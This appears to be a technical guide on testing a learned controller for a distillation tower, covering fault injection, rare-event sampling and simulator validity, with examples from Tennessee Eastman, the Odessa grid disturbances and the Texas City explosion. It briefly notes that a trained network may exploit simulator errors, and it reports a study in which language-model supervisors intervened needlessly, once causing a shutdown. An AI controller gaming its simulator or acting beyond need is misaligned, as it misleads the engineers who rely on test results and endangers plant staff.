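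**Jump at switch-over.** The PID loop's proportional term can jolt the outlet valve as soon as the loop takes over. To prevent this, the DCS can set the integral term so that the loop's first output equals the valve's current position. The loop then corrects the level gradually. Switching on the learned controller can also cause a jump, for example if its first command is 50% while the valve is at 40%. Limiting the valve's speed to 2 percentage points a minute prevents this.

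*Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a learned controller that can replace the standard one partway through an experiment on a live fusion device. This let the researchers test it at the end of an experiment without disturbing other scientists' work. The tower runs continuously and has no such end point, so the team should practise the switch on the simulator first.

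If communication is lost and nothing checks the connection, the outlet valve stays at its last command. If that command was 50%, the level falls from 50% to 40% in 20 minutes before the envelope limit triggers a handover. The usual remedy is a watchdog, a timer in the DCS that hands over control when the server stops sending a regular signal. The signal must depend on the program that runs the learned controller, because a separate part of the server could keep sending it after that program has crashed.

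### Why a bad controller can pass

Suppose the team replaces the network with a program that always sends 40% for the outlet valve and 50% for the steam valve. If the program responds on time and in the right format, it can pass all six tests, because they check only whether the right numbers reach the right places in time. It can also complete the gate's 72-hour run if the simulated feed never changes. But if the feed rises by 5%, the level climbs by 0.1 points a minute and leaves the envelope after 100 minutes.

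Such a program is useful at the start of virtual commissioning because engineers know what it should send, which makes wiring and software faults easier to find. They then have to repeat the tests with the real network.

Even with the real network, passing the 72-hour run is weak evidence that the network makes good decisions. The run contains only 288 decisions and probably won't include a serious upset unless the team stages one. A process model made of simple relations may not calculate purity at all. If the process model is the simulator used for training, the network may have learned to exploit its errors.

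The team can still use the connected system to find out whether the DCS changes the network's behaviour. Suppose the network trained on simulated valves that moved instantly. When it opened the outlet valve from 40% to 50%, the level fell by 7.5 points before the next decision. If the DCS limits the valve to 2 points a minute, the level falls by only 6.25 points. Over many decisions, the network could respond to this difference in ways that never appeared in training. The team can check for this by running the same feed changes with and without the DCS. If the levels differ by more than half a point, the team should add the DCS's limits to the training simulator, retrain the network and repeat the earlier tests.

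## Simulating rare upsets and searching for failures

The tower's first gate requires the learned controller to survive 500 simulated upsets. To choose them, the team should list the upsets people already know about, then have a computer search for failures nobody listed.

### Turning known upsets into test cases

The team can take a first list of upsets from a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the usual form of hazard review. In the chemical engineering dissertation *Predicting Alarm And Safety System Performance Using Simulation*, Moskowitz (2016) calls the procedure meticulous but qualitative. An entry for the tower might read "loss of feed: low base level, outlet pump runs dry", which contains no numbers to simulate. Incident records can supply numbers for upsets that have already happened at this plant or a similar one. Operators may also remember near misses that were never recorded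 because someone closed a valve in time.

The team then gives each upset a size, a speed and a starting time. Here are four examples for the tower, with invented figures.

| Upset | Source | Sizes | Speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed falls | Hazard study | 8%, 50% and 100% | At once, over 10 minutes, over 2 hours |
| Base leaks | Incident at a similar plant | 0.3, 1 and 2 points of level a minute | At once, over 10 minutes, over 2 hours |
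| Level sensor drifts | Maintenance records | 3, 8 and 15 points | Over 30 minutes, 2 hours, 4 hours |
| Steam pressure falls | Operators' memory | 5%, 20% and 50% | At once, over 10 minutes, over 2 hours |

The time at which an upset starts can determine whether a run tests the network or the PID loops, because the network acts only every 15 minutes. Suppose a leak lowers the level in the base by 1 percentage point a minute. If it starts just after a decision, the level falls from 50% to 40% in ten minutes, and the DCS hands over to the PID loops before the network's next decision. If it starts two minutes before a decision, the network receives a level of 48% and chooses the first response.

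Two faults that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. If the outlet valve sticks at 40%, its normal position, the level holds steady. If the feed falls by 8%, either controller can compensate by closing the outlet valve a little. If both happen, the level falls by 0.16 points a minute and reaches 30% after about two hours, because the PID loop for the level can move only the stuck valve. A learned controller might do better by using the steam valve. If closing that valve by 5 points adds half a point a minute to the base level, closing it by 1.6 points would hold the level steady but reduce purity somewhat.

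With three sizes, three speeds and three starting times, each upset needs 27 runs, so 12 upsets need 324. The 12 upsets form 66 pairs, and running every pair in every combination of settings would take 48,114 runs. At four simulated hours each, those runs would take eight days on a simulator 1,000 times faster than real time. Running every combination of three upsets would take 4.3 million runs and two years. For the gate, the team could run only the most severe version of each pair, once in each order. This adds 132 runs, for a total of 456, and leaves 44 of the gate's 500 runs for failures that a search finds later.

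Each upset should run twice with the same random noise, once with the learned controller and once with the existing PID loops. Suppose that out of 500 upsets, both controllers fail in 4, only the PID loops fail in 8, only the learned controller fails in 4, and neither fails in the other 484. The learned controller fails 8 times and the PID loops 12, but the learned controller still doesn't pass, because the gate allows a breach only in an upset where the PID loops also fail. The 4 upsets where both fail are a problem with the plant or its fallback, and would be worth fixing even if the project stopped.

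If the fallback relies on operators, the simulation needs a realistic delay before they respond. Moskowitz compared models of operators' response times with alarm records from a steam-methane reformer, a unit that makes hydrogen. Models that included how fast the temperature was changing, or how many alarms were active, matched the records much better than models that ignored both. A simulated operator who always responds after two minutes would therefore be unrealistic when 20 alarms are active.

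### Fault injection on the Tennessee Eastman process

Fault injection means deliberately making part of a simulated plant malfunction. Researchers often practise it on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that Downs and Vogel modelled on a real one and published in 1993. *On the Feasibility of Distinguishing Between Process Disturbances and Intrusions* (2017) describes a version with 41 measurements, 12 variables a controller can set and 20 built-in disturbances. It rates the loss of one reactant, feed A, among the hardest disturbances to handle, and shows that the flow reading for feed A looks almost identical when an attacker closes the feed valve. A scenario list should include both causes, because reopening the valve would help after the attack but do nothing if the supply of feed A were lost.

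*Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) tested language models as supervisors on this benchmark. The models could change setpoints or switch on ready-made control functions, while conventional PI loops (PID without the derivative term) moved the valves. Unlike the tower's controller, the models had no plant-specific training, but the test design is a useful example.

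Alhazmi, of the chemical company SABIC, wrote 13 scenarios and ran each with three sets of measurement noise, which gave 39 runs of up to 48 simulated hours each. Five scenarios needed no intervention. Another five, including one that combined two disturbances, made the plant shut down under the basic PI loops. The last three changed the product grade by more than those loops could follow. Alhazmi finalized the scenarios before running any language model on them and developed the prompt on a separate set of scenarios.

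The basic loops failed in 15 of the 39 runs. A fuller conventional control system and the main language model, Claude Sonnet-5 at its high reasoning setting, failed in none. In the 15 runs where the basic loops failed, the model kept the peak reactor pressure slightly lower than the fuller conventional system did, but it also cut the reactant feed to about 19% below that system's level. A comparison that counted only shutdowns would not have shown this reduction in feed.

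The study also shows why a scenario should specify the plant's starting state as well as the size of the upset. The basic control loops could handle the loss of feed A at normal production, but the same loss shut the plant down at maximum production. Mild upsets are also worth simulating. Across four model configurations, the supervisor intervened in 42 of the 60 runs that needed no action, and one of those interventions caused a shutdown.

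The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. A fixed table of rules kept the plant running just as well, although it identified the cause in only 2 of the 15 dangerous runs, while the model identified all 15. Every dangerous scenario had a known remedy that the supervisor could switch on. The three runs of each scenario differed only in measurement noise, so the 39 runs covered 13 situations, none of which included an artificially broken sensor or valve.

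*DEPLOY-RL* tests controllers trained with reinforcement learning, which are more like the tower's. On Tennessee Eastman, it uses 21 disturbances, with added noise and sticking valves. Of the controllers that passed its statistical gate there, 5.1% were unsafe in the simulator. Its safety score combines limit violations, the worst outcomes and recovery time, so a controller can briefly break a limit and still pass, which the tower's gate would not allow.

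Tests should include some upsets that were not in the controller's training. *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024) tested controllers for a simulated stirred reactor on a disturbance not included in training. A purely learned controller followed its setpoint poorly both before and after the disturbance, while a version with a built-in PID loop rejected the disturbance well. This result gives some support for keeping PID loops beneath a learned controller, though it comes from only one simulated reactor.

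### Searching for failures nobody listed

The simplest search is random simulation. The team gives each feature of an upset a probability distribution, draws thousands of combinations and counts the failures. If the upsets are drawn at random from the same distribution as real ones, and a controller survives *n* of them, the team can be 95% confident that its failure probability is below about 3/*n*. For 500 upsets that is 0.6%. If the tower has one serious upset every two years, the controller would then fail at most about once in 330 years. People chose most of the gate's 500 upsets, so passing all of them does not support any such figure.

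Random simulation is also slow at finding rare failures. If one run in 100,000 fails, the team needs about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At four simulated hours per run, the runs would take the fast simulator 50 days.

**Importance sampling** saves time by drawing dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correcting for it. If *p*(*x*) is the real probability of condition *x* and *q*(*x*) is the probability with which the team draws it, the estimated failure probability is

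$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where *I* is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose one upset in 1,000 is severe, and the controller fails in 20% of severe upsets and in no others. The true failure probability is 0.0002, so 1,000 ordinary random runs would probably contain no failures. If the team makes half of its 1,000 runs severe, it will see about 100 failures. Each counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a failure, so the estimate is 100 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0002, with a typical error of about 10%. Ordinary random simulation would need about 550,000 runs to be as accurate.

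The weakness is that the team has to guess which conditions are dangerous. If it never simulates a cold feed, the estimate leaves out every failure that a cold feed causes, and the team can't tell from the result that they are missing.

**Falsification** looks for a failure without estimating its probability. The team measures how close each run came to a limit. For the tower's base level *L*, the margin is

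$$m = \min_t \min\bigl(L(t) - 30,\; 70 - L(t)\bigr)$$

An optimiser changes the upset to make the margin *m* as small as possible, and a negative *m* is a failure. Suppose four successive runs reach lowest levels of 44%, 41%, 37% and 31%. All four pass, but the optimiser can use their margins of 14, 11, 7 and 1 percentage points to find which changes bring the tower closer to its limit. It can get stuck at an upset where every small change increases the margin, even though a very different upset would cause a failure, so the team should start it from many different upsets.

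**Adaptive stress testing** looks for failures that are also likely. A second program learns, usually by reinforcement learning, to choose disturbances step by step. It gets a large reward if the controller fails and loses points for each improbable disturbance. Suppose each step's disturbance is drawn independently from a normal distribution. Ten pushes of one standard deviation in the same direction are then about 1,800 times as likely as one push of five standard deviations and nine of zero. If both sequences cause a failure, the program gets more reward for the ten small pushes. A person listing disturbances to test would more easily think of the single large push. The method can find one likely way to fail, but it doesn't estimate the total probability of failure.

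*DEPLOY-RL* instead fits a statistical model that takes little compute to the runs so far and uses it to choose the next conditions. It favours conditions that are likely in service and for which the predicted score is uncertain and close to the pass mark. This search took 152 simulations per controller, compared with 280 for adaptive stress testing. When both methods were adjusted to give a verdict on 85% of controllers, 4.8% of the controllers the new search approved were unsafe, compared with 8.8% for adaptive stress testing. The new search's developers made this comparison themselves, and they say its statistical model suits only about five to ten varying conditions. A tower with 20 uncertain quantities would need a different method.

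### Forward-flux sampling

Some failures occur without a single large fault, because small fluctuations in the feed, the steam and the sensors may happen to push the same way for an hour. Engineers can use path sampling to study how a process moves from normal operation to such a failure. *Forward Flux Sampling for rare event simulations* (Allen, Valeriani and ten Wolde, 2009) reviews one path sampling method, which physicists developed to study events such as crystal formation. Telecommunications engineers had already used a similar method, RESTART, to model networks.

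Forward-flux sampling divides the path to a rare event into shorter segments that are easier to simulate. For a low level in the tower, the team could start an excursion when the level falls to 45% and set five further thresholds at 42%, 39%, 36%, 33% and 30%, with the last counting as failure. The calculation then has four steps.

1. The team simulates ordinary operation and saves the complete state of the system each time the tower level falls through 45%. Dividing the number of crossings by the simulated time gives the rate of excursions.
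2. It restarts the simulation many times from randomly chosen saved states, with new random noise each time. A run ends when the tower level reaches 42% or recovers to normal. The share that reaches 42% is the first probability, and the team saves the state at the end of each of those runs.
3. It restarts from the states saved at 42% to find the share that reaches 39%, and repeats this down to 30%.
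4. It multiplies the shares to get the probability that an excursion ends in failure, and multiplies that by the rate of excursions to get the failure rate.

If one run in ten succeeds at each of the five stages, the probability is

$$P = 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.00001$$

or 1 in 100,000 per excursion. If the tower has three excursions a day, the level will reach 30% about once every 91 years.

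With 1,000 runs at each stage, the whole estimate needs 5,000 short runs. Allen and colleagues give an approximate formula for its error, which assumes that the results at different levels are independent. If *pᵢ* is the share that succeeds at stage *i* and *Mᵢ* is the number of runs, then

$$\text{relative error} \approx \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{5}\frac{1-p_i}{p_i\,M_i}} = \sqrt{5 \times \frac{0.9}{0.1 \times 1{,}000}} \approx 21\%$$

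Reaching the same accuracy by simulating excursions from start to finish would require about 2.2 million of them. At three excursions a day, that is 2,000 years of simulated operation, which would take two years to compute on the fast simulator. The 5,000 short runs take five hours of computing if they average an hour of plant time each, and collecting 100 starting states adds less than an hour.

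The independence assumption can fail. If only a few of the 100 starting states have descendants that reach 33%, the later runs resemble one another and the real error exceeds 21%. For a model of a genetic switch that Allen and colleagues discuss, the efficiency formula was wrong by up to a factor of ten. Repeating the whole procedure with fresh starting states gives a more reliable measure of the spread.

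Besides temperatures and levels, a saved state for the tower has to include the time since the last decision, the integral terms of the PID loops, the DCS timers and any memory in the network. If a restart resets the 15-minute clock, for example, the network can act at a time when it otherwise could not.

The restarts also need random disturbances, or every run from a saved state would be identical. The tower's feed and sensors can supply them.

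Forward-flux sampling is poorly suited to sudden faults. If the feed pump trips, the level falls through all five levels within minutes. The rare part is the trip itself, and waiting for it in step 1 would take as long as ordinary simulation. The team should inject that fault directly and use forward-flux sampling for failures that build up gradually.

### A stirred reactor that goes cold

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and their colleagues have applied path sampling to a simulated stirred reactor. The reactor had either no controller or a conventional one. None of the studies described here tested a learned controller, so the results are evidence only about the search methods.

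The reaction gives off heat, and a water jacket cools the tank. With the same feed and cooling, the reactor can settle in a hot state, where much of the feed reacts, or a cold one, where little does. The desired temperature is about 800 K. Random noise can occasionally tip the reactor from the hot state into the cold one.

Moskowitz used transition path sampling, which starts from a known path to failure. He produced this path by pushing the simulated reactor in the same direction every minute for an hour. A program then picked a random moment on the path, changed the conditions slightly, and calculated a new path forwards and backwards from there. It discarded any path that no longer led from normal operation to failure, and usually rejected one that was much less probable than the last. Running the equations of a chemical process backwards is numerically unstable, so he had to solve an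 optimisation problem to find each new starting state.

Moskowitz's reactor had a PI controller that kept the temperature near 800 K by changing how long the liquid stayed in the tank. Noise that would have put out the uncontrolled reactor had far less effect on the controlled one. The search still found 100,000 distinct failure paths, which fell into two groups. It found roughly 20,000 paths in the first group before it began to find the second, so a search a tenth as long would have found only one group. Moskowitz suggests that a third group may exist too far from the others for the program to reach. Making larger changes to each path helped the program move between the groups, but it then had to try about a million paths to accept 100,000. He and four colleagues published the method in 2018.

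Sudarshan, Seider and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Rare Safety and Reliability Events Using Forward-Flux Sampling*, used forward-flux sampling to avoid the backward calculation. They added noise only to the feed concentration, drawing a new value every 0.01 minutes. An excursion began when the temperature fell to 650 K, and the further levels were at 580, 510, 440 and 370 K. They collected about 100 starting states and ran about 100 short simulations from each level. In what they call the brute-force method, they also ran the simulation from start to finish until it had failed about 100 times. The table shows their failure rates for the uncontrolled reactor, converted to average times before failure.

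| Average time the liquid stays in the tank | Forward-flux sampling | Brute force |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 minutes | 5.0 hours | 5.9 hours |
| 0.51 minutes | 20 hours | 21 hours |
| 0.52 minutes | 3.7 days | 3.4 days |
| 0.53 minutes | 23 days | Too slow to calculate |

The two methods agree to within about 20% where both worked, which is good for so few runs. At 0.53 minutes, an excursion began about every 112 minutes and one in 297 ended in failure, so brute-force simulation would have needed more than six years of simulated operation to collect 100 failures. Sudarshan and colleagues say that forward-flux sampling cut the time to find rare paths from weeks to minutes.

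Keeping the liquid in the tank 6% longer made failure about 110 times rarer. Stronger control also made failure rarer. Sudarshan and colleagues added a proportional controller, which changed the flow of cooling water in proportion to the temperature error, and tested three gains. At the highest gain, no run fell from 440 to 370 K, so they moved the final level to 390 K and added levels in between. The failure rate at that gain is therefore the rate of a slightly milder event than the one used for the other rates.

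The assumed noise affected the results more than a moderate controller did. Sudarshan and colleagues fitted formulas to their failure rates at 0.53 minutes. According to those formulas, adding a controller with the middle gain at a noise variance of 0.04 makes failure about 23% less frequent, while raising the variance to 0.05 without a controller makes it 2.7 times as frequent. A team that slightly underestimated the noise could therefore estimate a lower failure rate for an uncontrolled reactor than a controlled one actually has.

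Extending such a formula to quieter conditions is risky too. At a variance of 0.02, the formula for the uncontrolled reactor gives 97 days before failure, while the direct calculation gives 23.

How long the noise persists matters as well as its size. Independent errors drawn every 0.01 minutes largely cancel, so their average over a minute is typically a tenth as large as a single error. A weak batch of feed from a supplier causes an error that lasts for hours and doesn't cancel. The tower's team should measure how long its disturbances last before trusting a failure rate from any of these methods.

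Results from other studies also depend on their assumptions. For the reformer, Moskowitz estimated that a severe loss of steam pressure would lead to an automatic shutdown about 5% of the time. He warns that the distribution chosen for the pressure loss significantly affects such estimates. In *DEPLOY-RL*, an average of 4.4% of approved controllers across Tennessee Eastman and a papermaking simulator were unsafe when the test conditions matched those in service. The average rose to 7.2% with a 10% mismatch and 19.4% with a 30% mismatch. Regular recalibration cut the last figure to 9.2%, but it requires data from the new conditions.

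The tower's team could report a range of failure rates instead of one number. If the rate is once in 91 years with the best estimate of the noise and once in 12 years with the highest plausible estimate, the safety engineer should plan for one failure every 12 years.

### Using failure paths to set alarms

The team can also use the saved states to calculate how likely the process is to go on to fail from each one. In the tower example, with one success in ten at each stage, that probability is 1 in 1,000 at 39%, 1 in 100 at 36% and 1 in 10 at 33%. An alarm at 36% would therefore sound about 100 times for every failure. An alarm at 33% would sound about ten times but would leave less time to act.

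In *Path-Sampling and Machine Learning for Rare Abnormal Events*, Sudarshan, Seider and colleagues describe how their group developed this idea. In 2023 they fitted a formula that estimates the probability of failure from several measurements together, and used it to set alarms for the stirred reactor. In 2024 they revised the thresholds and recommended responses, and they report far fewer alarms in total.

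Their later work concerns a polystyrene reactor that a PID controller holds at an unstable operating point. Noise in the feed can push the reactor towards either an unsafe state or an unproductive one. XGBoost, a machine-learning model that combines many decision trees, estimates the probability of each failure while the reactor runs. The model doesn't control the reactor, but a similar estimate could help decide when to switch off a learned controller. The tower now hands over at a level of 40% in all conditions, although a level of 43% with the feed falling may be more dangerous than 39% with the feed rising.

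Such a prediction would need its own tests, since the model learns only from failures the search found. The fixed handover at 40% should stay in place as a fallback.

### Checking the failures that a search finds

A search can return failures that could never happen. An optimiser free to vary the tower's feed might swing it between 90% and 110% of normal every minute, in time with the outlet valve, even though the feed pump can't change speed that quickly. Like training, a search can also produce results that depend on errors in the simulator, which is often least reliable in unusual conditions. An engineer who knows the process therefore has to examine each failure.

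| Failure | What the team does |
|---|---|
| The feed changes faster than the pump allows | Limits the rate of change in the search and runs it again |
| The simulated tower loses liquid that has nowhere to go | Corrects the simulator and repeats the affected tests |
| A slow leak and a drifting sensor defeat the learned controller, but not the PID loops | Fails the controller and retrains it, or narrows its operating envelope |
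| The same leak and drift also defeat the PID loops | Improves the fallback, the alarms or the equipment |

The team should rule out a failure only if it is physically impossible, for example because the pump cannot accelerate that fast. They should not rule it out just because nobody has seen it before, since the purpose of the search is to find such upsets.

Retraining on a failure can teach the controller to handle that exact case and little else. If the search found a leak of 0.7 points a minute with a sensor drift of 6 points, the 44 open places in the gate could include variants the training team hasn't seen, such as leaks of 0.5 and 0.9 points a minute with other drifts and starting times. The search also has to run again on the retrained controller, which may now fail in different cases.

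## When simulators are wrong about upsets

A search for failures can find only those the simulator can reproduce. The tower's simulator may have passed every check against the plant's records, but those records contain very few serious upsets. The sim-to-real gap in normal operation is therefore a poor guide to errors during an upset, which can be much larger.

### How an accurate model fails

In the simple model of the tower's base, an outlet valve that is 40% open drains 2 percentage points of level a minute. The real flow is also roughly proportional to the square root of the pressure difference across the valve. If that difference stays near 4 bar all year, a model that ignores it will still fit the year's records. If a partial blockage downstream cuts the difference to 1 bar, the outflow halves. With the valve left at 40%, the real level rises from 50% by 1 point a minute and reaches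 70% in 20 minutes, while the simulated level stays at 50%. If the pressure downstream rises above the pressure in the tower, liquid may flow backwards, which a formula written for forward flow can't calculate.

Some physics matters only during an upset. Vapour normally rises through the holes in a tower's trays while liquid runs down. Too much vapour holds the liquid up on the trays, which engineers call flooding, and the separation fails. Boiling liquid can also enter a pipe designed only for vapour. The pressure drop of the resulting mixture of liquid and vapour follows different equations from those for either one alone.

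Bought-in equipment may have protection that doesn't appear on any process drawing. For example, the motor drives on the tower's feed pump and cooling-water pump might both switch off after a voltage dip of a tenth of a second. The plant would lose both pumps at once, though the hazard review may have treated their failures as separate.

Sensors can give misleading readings when the true value goes off their scale. One common level sensor, the displacer, measures the buoyant force on a submerged rod. Once liquid covers the whole rod, the reading can't rise further. If the liquid then warms and its density falls by 15%, the reading drops from 100% to about 85%, even if the tower is still filling. A simulator that gives the controller the true level will never reproduce this error.

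### The Odessa disturbances

The North American electricity grid provides unusually good evidence on simulator errors during upsets, because grid operators have simulation models of solar and wind farms and can compare the models' predictions with recorded disturbances. The farms used programmed controls, not learned ones, so the evidence is about simulation models and does not bear directly on machine learning.

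A solar farm's inverters convert direct current from the panels into alternating current for the grid. On 9 May 2021, a failed part caused a short circuit at a gas-fired power station near Odessa, Texas, which a circuit breaker cleared within a twentieth of a second. *Odessa Disturbance* (2021), a report by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) and its regional counterpart, Texas RE, gives the total loss of generation as 1,340 megawatts (MW). The power station accounted for only 192 MW of this and wind farms for 36 MW. The other 1,112 MW, about a quarter of the Texas grid's solar output, came from solar farms, some of them up to 200 miles away.

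The solar farms' own controls and protection had reduced the output. The short circuit had not cut off any of the farms. The table lists the causes and whether each of two kinds of simulation model can represent them.

| Cause | Solar output lost (MW) | Standard planning model | Detailed electrical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverters lost track of the timing of the grid's voltage | 389 | No | Yes |
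| Overvoltage at the inverters | 269 | No | Yes |
| Inverters paused at low voltage, and the farm's main controller slowed their recovery | 153 | Not rated | Not rated |
| Overvoltage on the farm's internal power lines | 147 | No | Yes |
| Inverters probably misread the frequency | 48 | No | Yes |
| A relay on an internal line detected low frequency | 21 | No | No |
| Unknown or not analysed | 85 | – | – |

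The standard planning model works with average voltages and advances in steps of a quarter of a cycle, about 4 milliseconds. Some inverters disconnected as soon as the voltage exceeded 1.3 times its normal peak, which can happen in spikes lasting only a few milliseconds. The rows marked "No" add up to 874 MW, so the standard model could not have represented at least that much of the loss, whatever its settings.

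Detailed electrical models simulate the voltage wave itself. ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, had such models for 15 of the 18 affected solar farms it reviewed. It had also tested both kinds of model with simulated voltage rises and jumps in the timing of the voltage, but for several farms those tests had not shown the trips that later occurred. According to NERC and Texas RE, the models appeared to lack the inverters' actual protection, including thresholds that manufacturers had fixed in the software, and more detailed equations don't make up for missing protection. ERCOT had not finished comparing each model with its farm's behaviour when the report came out, so the number of faulty detailed models was still unknown.

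ERCOT's studies had simulated this type of short circuit before but had not predicted the loss. The people running the farms often knew little beyond what was in the models. The owner of the farm that lost 147 MW, for example, could not explain what the relays on its internal lines were protecting.

In a second disturbance near Odessa in 2022, inverters from three manufacturers lost 1,710 MW of output, compared with 1,088 MW in 2021 (ERCOT, 2022). Texas was adding solar farms quickly, and the two disturbances may have differed in severity, so the increase doesn't prove that the farms had become less reliable.

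ERCOT (2022) describes a farm that lost 150 MW in 2021 because its inverters could no longer follow the timing of the voltage. The owner disabled the function that had tripped them, but in 2022 the farm lost 133 MW when the timing jumped and another function tripped the inverters. If engineers had corrected the farm's model only for the 2021 trip, a simulation of the 2022 upset would probably have shown the farm staying connected. After an upset, the tower's team should therefore ask suppliers to list every protective function in their equipment, including those that did not act.

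### What NERC found in the models

NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Model Quality Deficiencies* (June 2024) warned the industry about ten large disturbances since 2016 in which solar farms and other plants with inverters unexpectedly lost nearly 15,000 MW in total. About 10,000 MW of that had come since 2020. NERC named poor modelling and poor study practices as contributing causes and required owners to report their equipment settings.

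NERC (2025) published the combined results in April. For 150 facilities, it compared the settings owners reported from the field with those in the owners' model files and in the models used to study the whole grid.

| Setting | Field matches owner's model | Field matches grid-wide model |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the plant responds to changes in frequency | 87% | 87% |
| How strongly it responds to high frequency | 40% | 30% |
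| Voltage below which it enters its low-voltage mode | 38% | 27% |
| Voltage above which it enters its high-voltage mode | 52% | 37% |

The on/off setting in the model usually matched the real one, but the voltage thresholds, which determine how a plant behaves in a disturbance, often did not. A model with the wrong threshold can appear accurate until the voltage crosses either the real threshold or the modelled one.

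Some of these mismatches may be clerical errors. Owners copied their model settings into NERC's form by hand, and only 69% of the entries for the response to high frequency matched the owners' own files. For low voltage, 93% matched, so copying errors are a less likely explanation for the 38% in the table. But NERC relied on what owners reported from the field, and many owners needed help from manufacturers or consultants to do so.

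In March 2021, before the first Odessa disturbance, ERCOT began requiring new plants to provide validated detailed models and to check that adjustable settings match those in the field. The rule did not apply to existing plants, which had most of the problems. After the disturbance, NERC and Texas RE recommended that ERCOT recreate the recorded events in a model of the whole Texas grid.

In the 2024 alert, NERC also asked manufacturers to compare each model with the measured behaviour of the real hardware, and owners to update the model whenever software or settings change. NERC calls the comparison validation and separates it from verification, which only checks that the model and the equipment have the same settings. For the tower's pump drives, verification means reading the voltage threshold from the drive, and validation means dipping the voltage on a test bench and recording what the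 drive does.

Owners had to answer the alert's questions, but they face no penalty for ignoring its recommendations. In 2025 NERC called for a stronger alert, though the actions it recommended would also be voluntary. NERC said that changing the standard contract for connecting plants to the grid would be a more efficient remedy because it would be mandatory.

These results don't clearly show whether the changes have helped. The 2025 figures cover models already in use, so they are more useful as a baseline than as evidence of whether the alert worked. The repaired farm that tripped again in 2022 is a bad sign, but it is only one farm. A convincing test would compare the loss that updated models predict for a new disturbance with the loss that recorders measure.

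### Reconstructing the Texas City accident

On 23 March 2005, a distillation tower at BP's Texas City refinery flooded and overpressurised during a restart. The resulting explosions killed 15 workers and injured 180, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's summary, *BP America (Texas City) Refinery Explosion* (2007). Engineers have since tried to reproduce the accident with dynamic simulators.

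Most simulations would miss some of what happened at Texas City. *A Dynamic HAZOP Case Study Using the Texas City Refinery Explosion* (Isimite and Rubini, 2016) reports that the operators filled the tower for more than three hours with no liquid leaving it. The procedure called for an outlet valve to be 50% open and under automatic control, but the operators kept it closed because they worried that a low level would trip the feed and interrupt the restart. A simulated operator who always follows the procedure would not keep the valve closed.

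The level reading was wrong too. EHS Today's *CSB on Refinery Blast* (2005) reported that the indicator showed the level falling back towards normal from 7:30 a.m. until the explosion at 1:20 p.m. The sensor was a displacer, and *Texas City Refinery explosion* (Gurung, Jayadeep and colleagues, 2020) notes that its calibration did not suit the density of the liquid. This reading would not have prompted any controller that relied on it, learned or not, to stop the feed.

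An ordinary distillation model was little use for reconstructing the accident, because the tower was filling with liquid and not separating anything. *Increasing the Understanding of the BP Texas City Refinery Accident* (Manca, Brambilla and Villa, 2011) instead models the tower as a tank with the same free volume. The model included the liquid's expansion as it warmed, but this alone could not explain why liquid came out of the top. Manca and colleagues therefore added vapour bubbles, which formed when the hot feed began to boil and took up space as they rose.

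Even then, the result depended on the size of the holes in the trays. If the holes were smaller than 8 millimetres, the simulated tower overflowed. With larger holes it flooded, but no liquid came out of the top. Smaller holes produce smaller bubbles, which rise more slowly, so the liquid holds more vapour at any moment. This explanation is plausible, but a modeller who is free to choose the hole size can determine whether the simulation reproduces the accident.

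Isimite and Rubini also used a tank. Their simulated level reached 47.9 metres at 1:12 p.m., while the investigators had reported 48 metres at 1:02 p.m. Ten minutes is a small error after hours of filling, but liquid left the top at about 1:14 p.m., only about 12 minutes after the time the investigators reported. They also say that *Dynamic simulation of the BP Texas City refinery accident* (Manca and Brambilla, 2012) failed to explain the flow of liquid and vapour beyond the relief valves because important details of the valves were missing.

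Manenti, D'Adamo and colleagues (2010), in *Dynamic Simulation of Chemical Processes and Operational Scenarios*, argue that no model can properly describe equipment outside the range for which the model is valid. They recommend a detailed simulation up to the accident and a simplified one for the accident itself. Their simplified model was two drums and a long pipe, and they set its feed changes to reproduce the known timetable, so its agreement with that timetable is weak evidence that the model is right. Their general claim is more convincing for the trays and the relief pipe than for the filling of the tower, where it is too strong because a simple balance of liquid in and out gave roughly the right level.

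### Marking the validated range

The tower's team should record the range over which it has compared the simulator with the plant, and build that range into the simulator. The result might look like this, with invented figures:

| Quantity | Validated range | Operating envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Feed flow | 85–115% of normal | 90–110% of normal |
| Steam valve | 42–58% open | 45–55% open |
| Base level | 35–65% | 40–60% |
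| Pressure difference across the outlet valve | 3.5–4.5 bar | 3.7–4.3 bar |

The last row is a limit the team would add to the envelope after discovering that the model ignores pressure. The range should also cover combinations of values and how fast they change. If the records never contain high feed and low steam together, the simulator has not been validated for that combination, even if each value is within its own range.

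During every test, the simulator should log when a quantity first leaves the validated range. If the controller passes all 500 upsets but 210 of them leave the range, the team should report 290 passes within the range and 210 flagged results. A single pass rate would hide how many of the severe upsets were flagged. Most of them will be among the 210, since a total loss of feed, for example, leaves the range immediately.

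**Replaying past upsets.** The team can widen the range by replaying recorded upsets, including the operators' actions, as it did with the held-out weeks. Start-ups and planned shutdowns also help, because they take the process through unusual conditions without an accident. If the simulator fails to reproduce an upset, engineers can add the missing physics or protection. They should then test the change on a different upset, because adjusting one number, such as the hole size at Texas City, can easily make a model fit a single event.

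Replays need good records, which are often missing. After the 2022 disturbance, ERCOT received the high-speed measurements it required from only 7 of 14 plants and retrieved data for five of the others itself. Some owners sent dozens of files without timestamps or descriptions. On the tower, a record with one reading every 15 minutes could miss the whole fall in level after a loss of feed. The DCS should save readings, valve positions, alarms and operator actions every second, using synchronised clocks.

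**Using flagged results.** A failure outside the validated range is worth investigating, but a pass there should not count as proof of safety. The team should ask what would protect the tower if the simulator were wrong. In the downstream blockage, for example, the outlet valve passes only half its normal flow at any opening. The learned controller can open it to at most 50%, which drains 1.25 points a minute while the feed adds 2, so the level keeps rising. The PID loops can open it fully and drain 2.5 points a minute, which is enough to lower the level. If the blockage is complete, the safety instrumented system has to stop the feed. Neither protection depends on the network making a good decision outside the validated range.

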